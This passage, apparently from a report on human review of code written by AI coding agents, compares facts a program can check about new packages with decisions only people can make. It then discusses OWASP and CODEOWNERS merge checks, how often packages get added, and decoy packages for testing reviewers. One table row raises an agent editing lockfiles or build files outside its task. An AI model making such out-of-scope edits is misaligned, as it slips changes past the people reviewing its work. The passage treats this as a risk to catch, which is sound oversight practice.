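| Whether the package exists, how old it is and whether it has known flaws | Whether the project needs it, or already has something that would do |
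| Whether it has an install script | Whether to let that script run |
| Which transitive packages it adds | Whether the feature is worth them |
| Whether the agent edited the lockfile or build files outside the task | Whether the edit belongs in this change |
| Whether the app slows down repeated failed logins | How many attempts to allow, and who can unlock an account |
| Whether one customer can open another's invoice | Which people should have access to which invoices |

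OWASP recommends automated checks that flag unexpected edits to lockfiles and build settings. It also recommends CODEOWNERS rules, which GitHub uses to require approval from named people for changes to certain files. A team could combine the two by having a program fill in the facts about each new package and block the merge until one of those people completes the record.

For packages, the remaining work looks manageable. If Twist and Zhang's count is right, about 13 in 1,000 pull requests would need a package record. Singla and colleagues' count of additions is much higher, so a team should measure its own rate before relying on this figure.

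Reviewing the logic an agent writes itself takes more work than reviewing its choice of packages, because nearly every feature contains some of that logic. No team can fill in a table like the one for the login for every function an agent writes, so it makes sense to do this only for code that handles logins, access rights, payments or personal data, and to rely on tests and ordinary review elsewhere.

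A required record can also become a formality. In Yang and colleagues' data, 18.9% of human reviews were approvals without scrutiny. A team can test whether its reviewers read the records by occasionally adding a harmless, unnecessary package to a pull request and seeing who objects.
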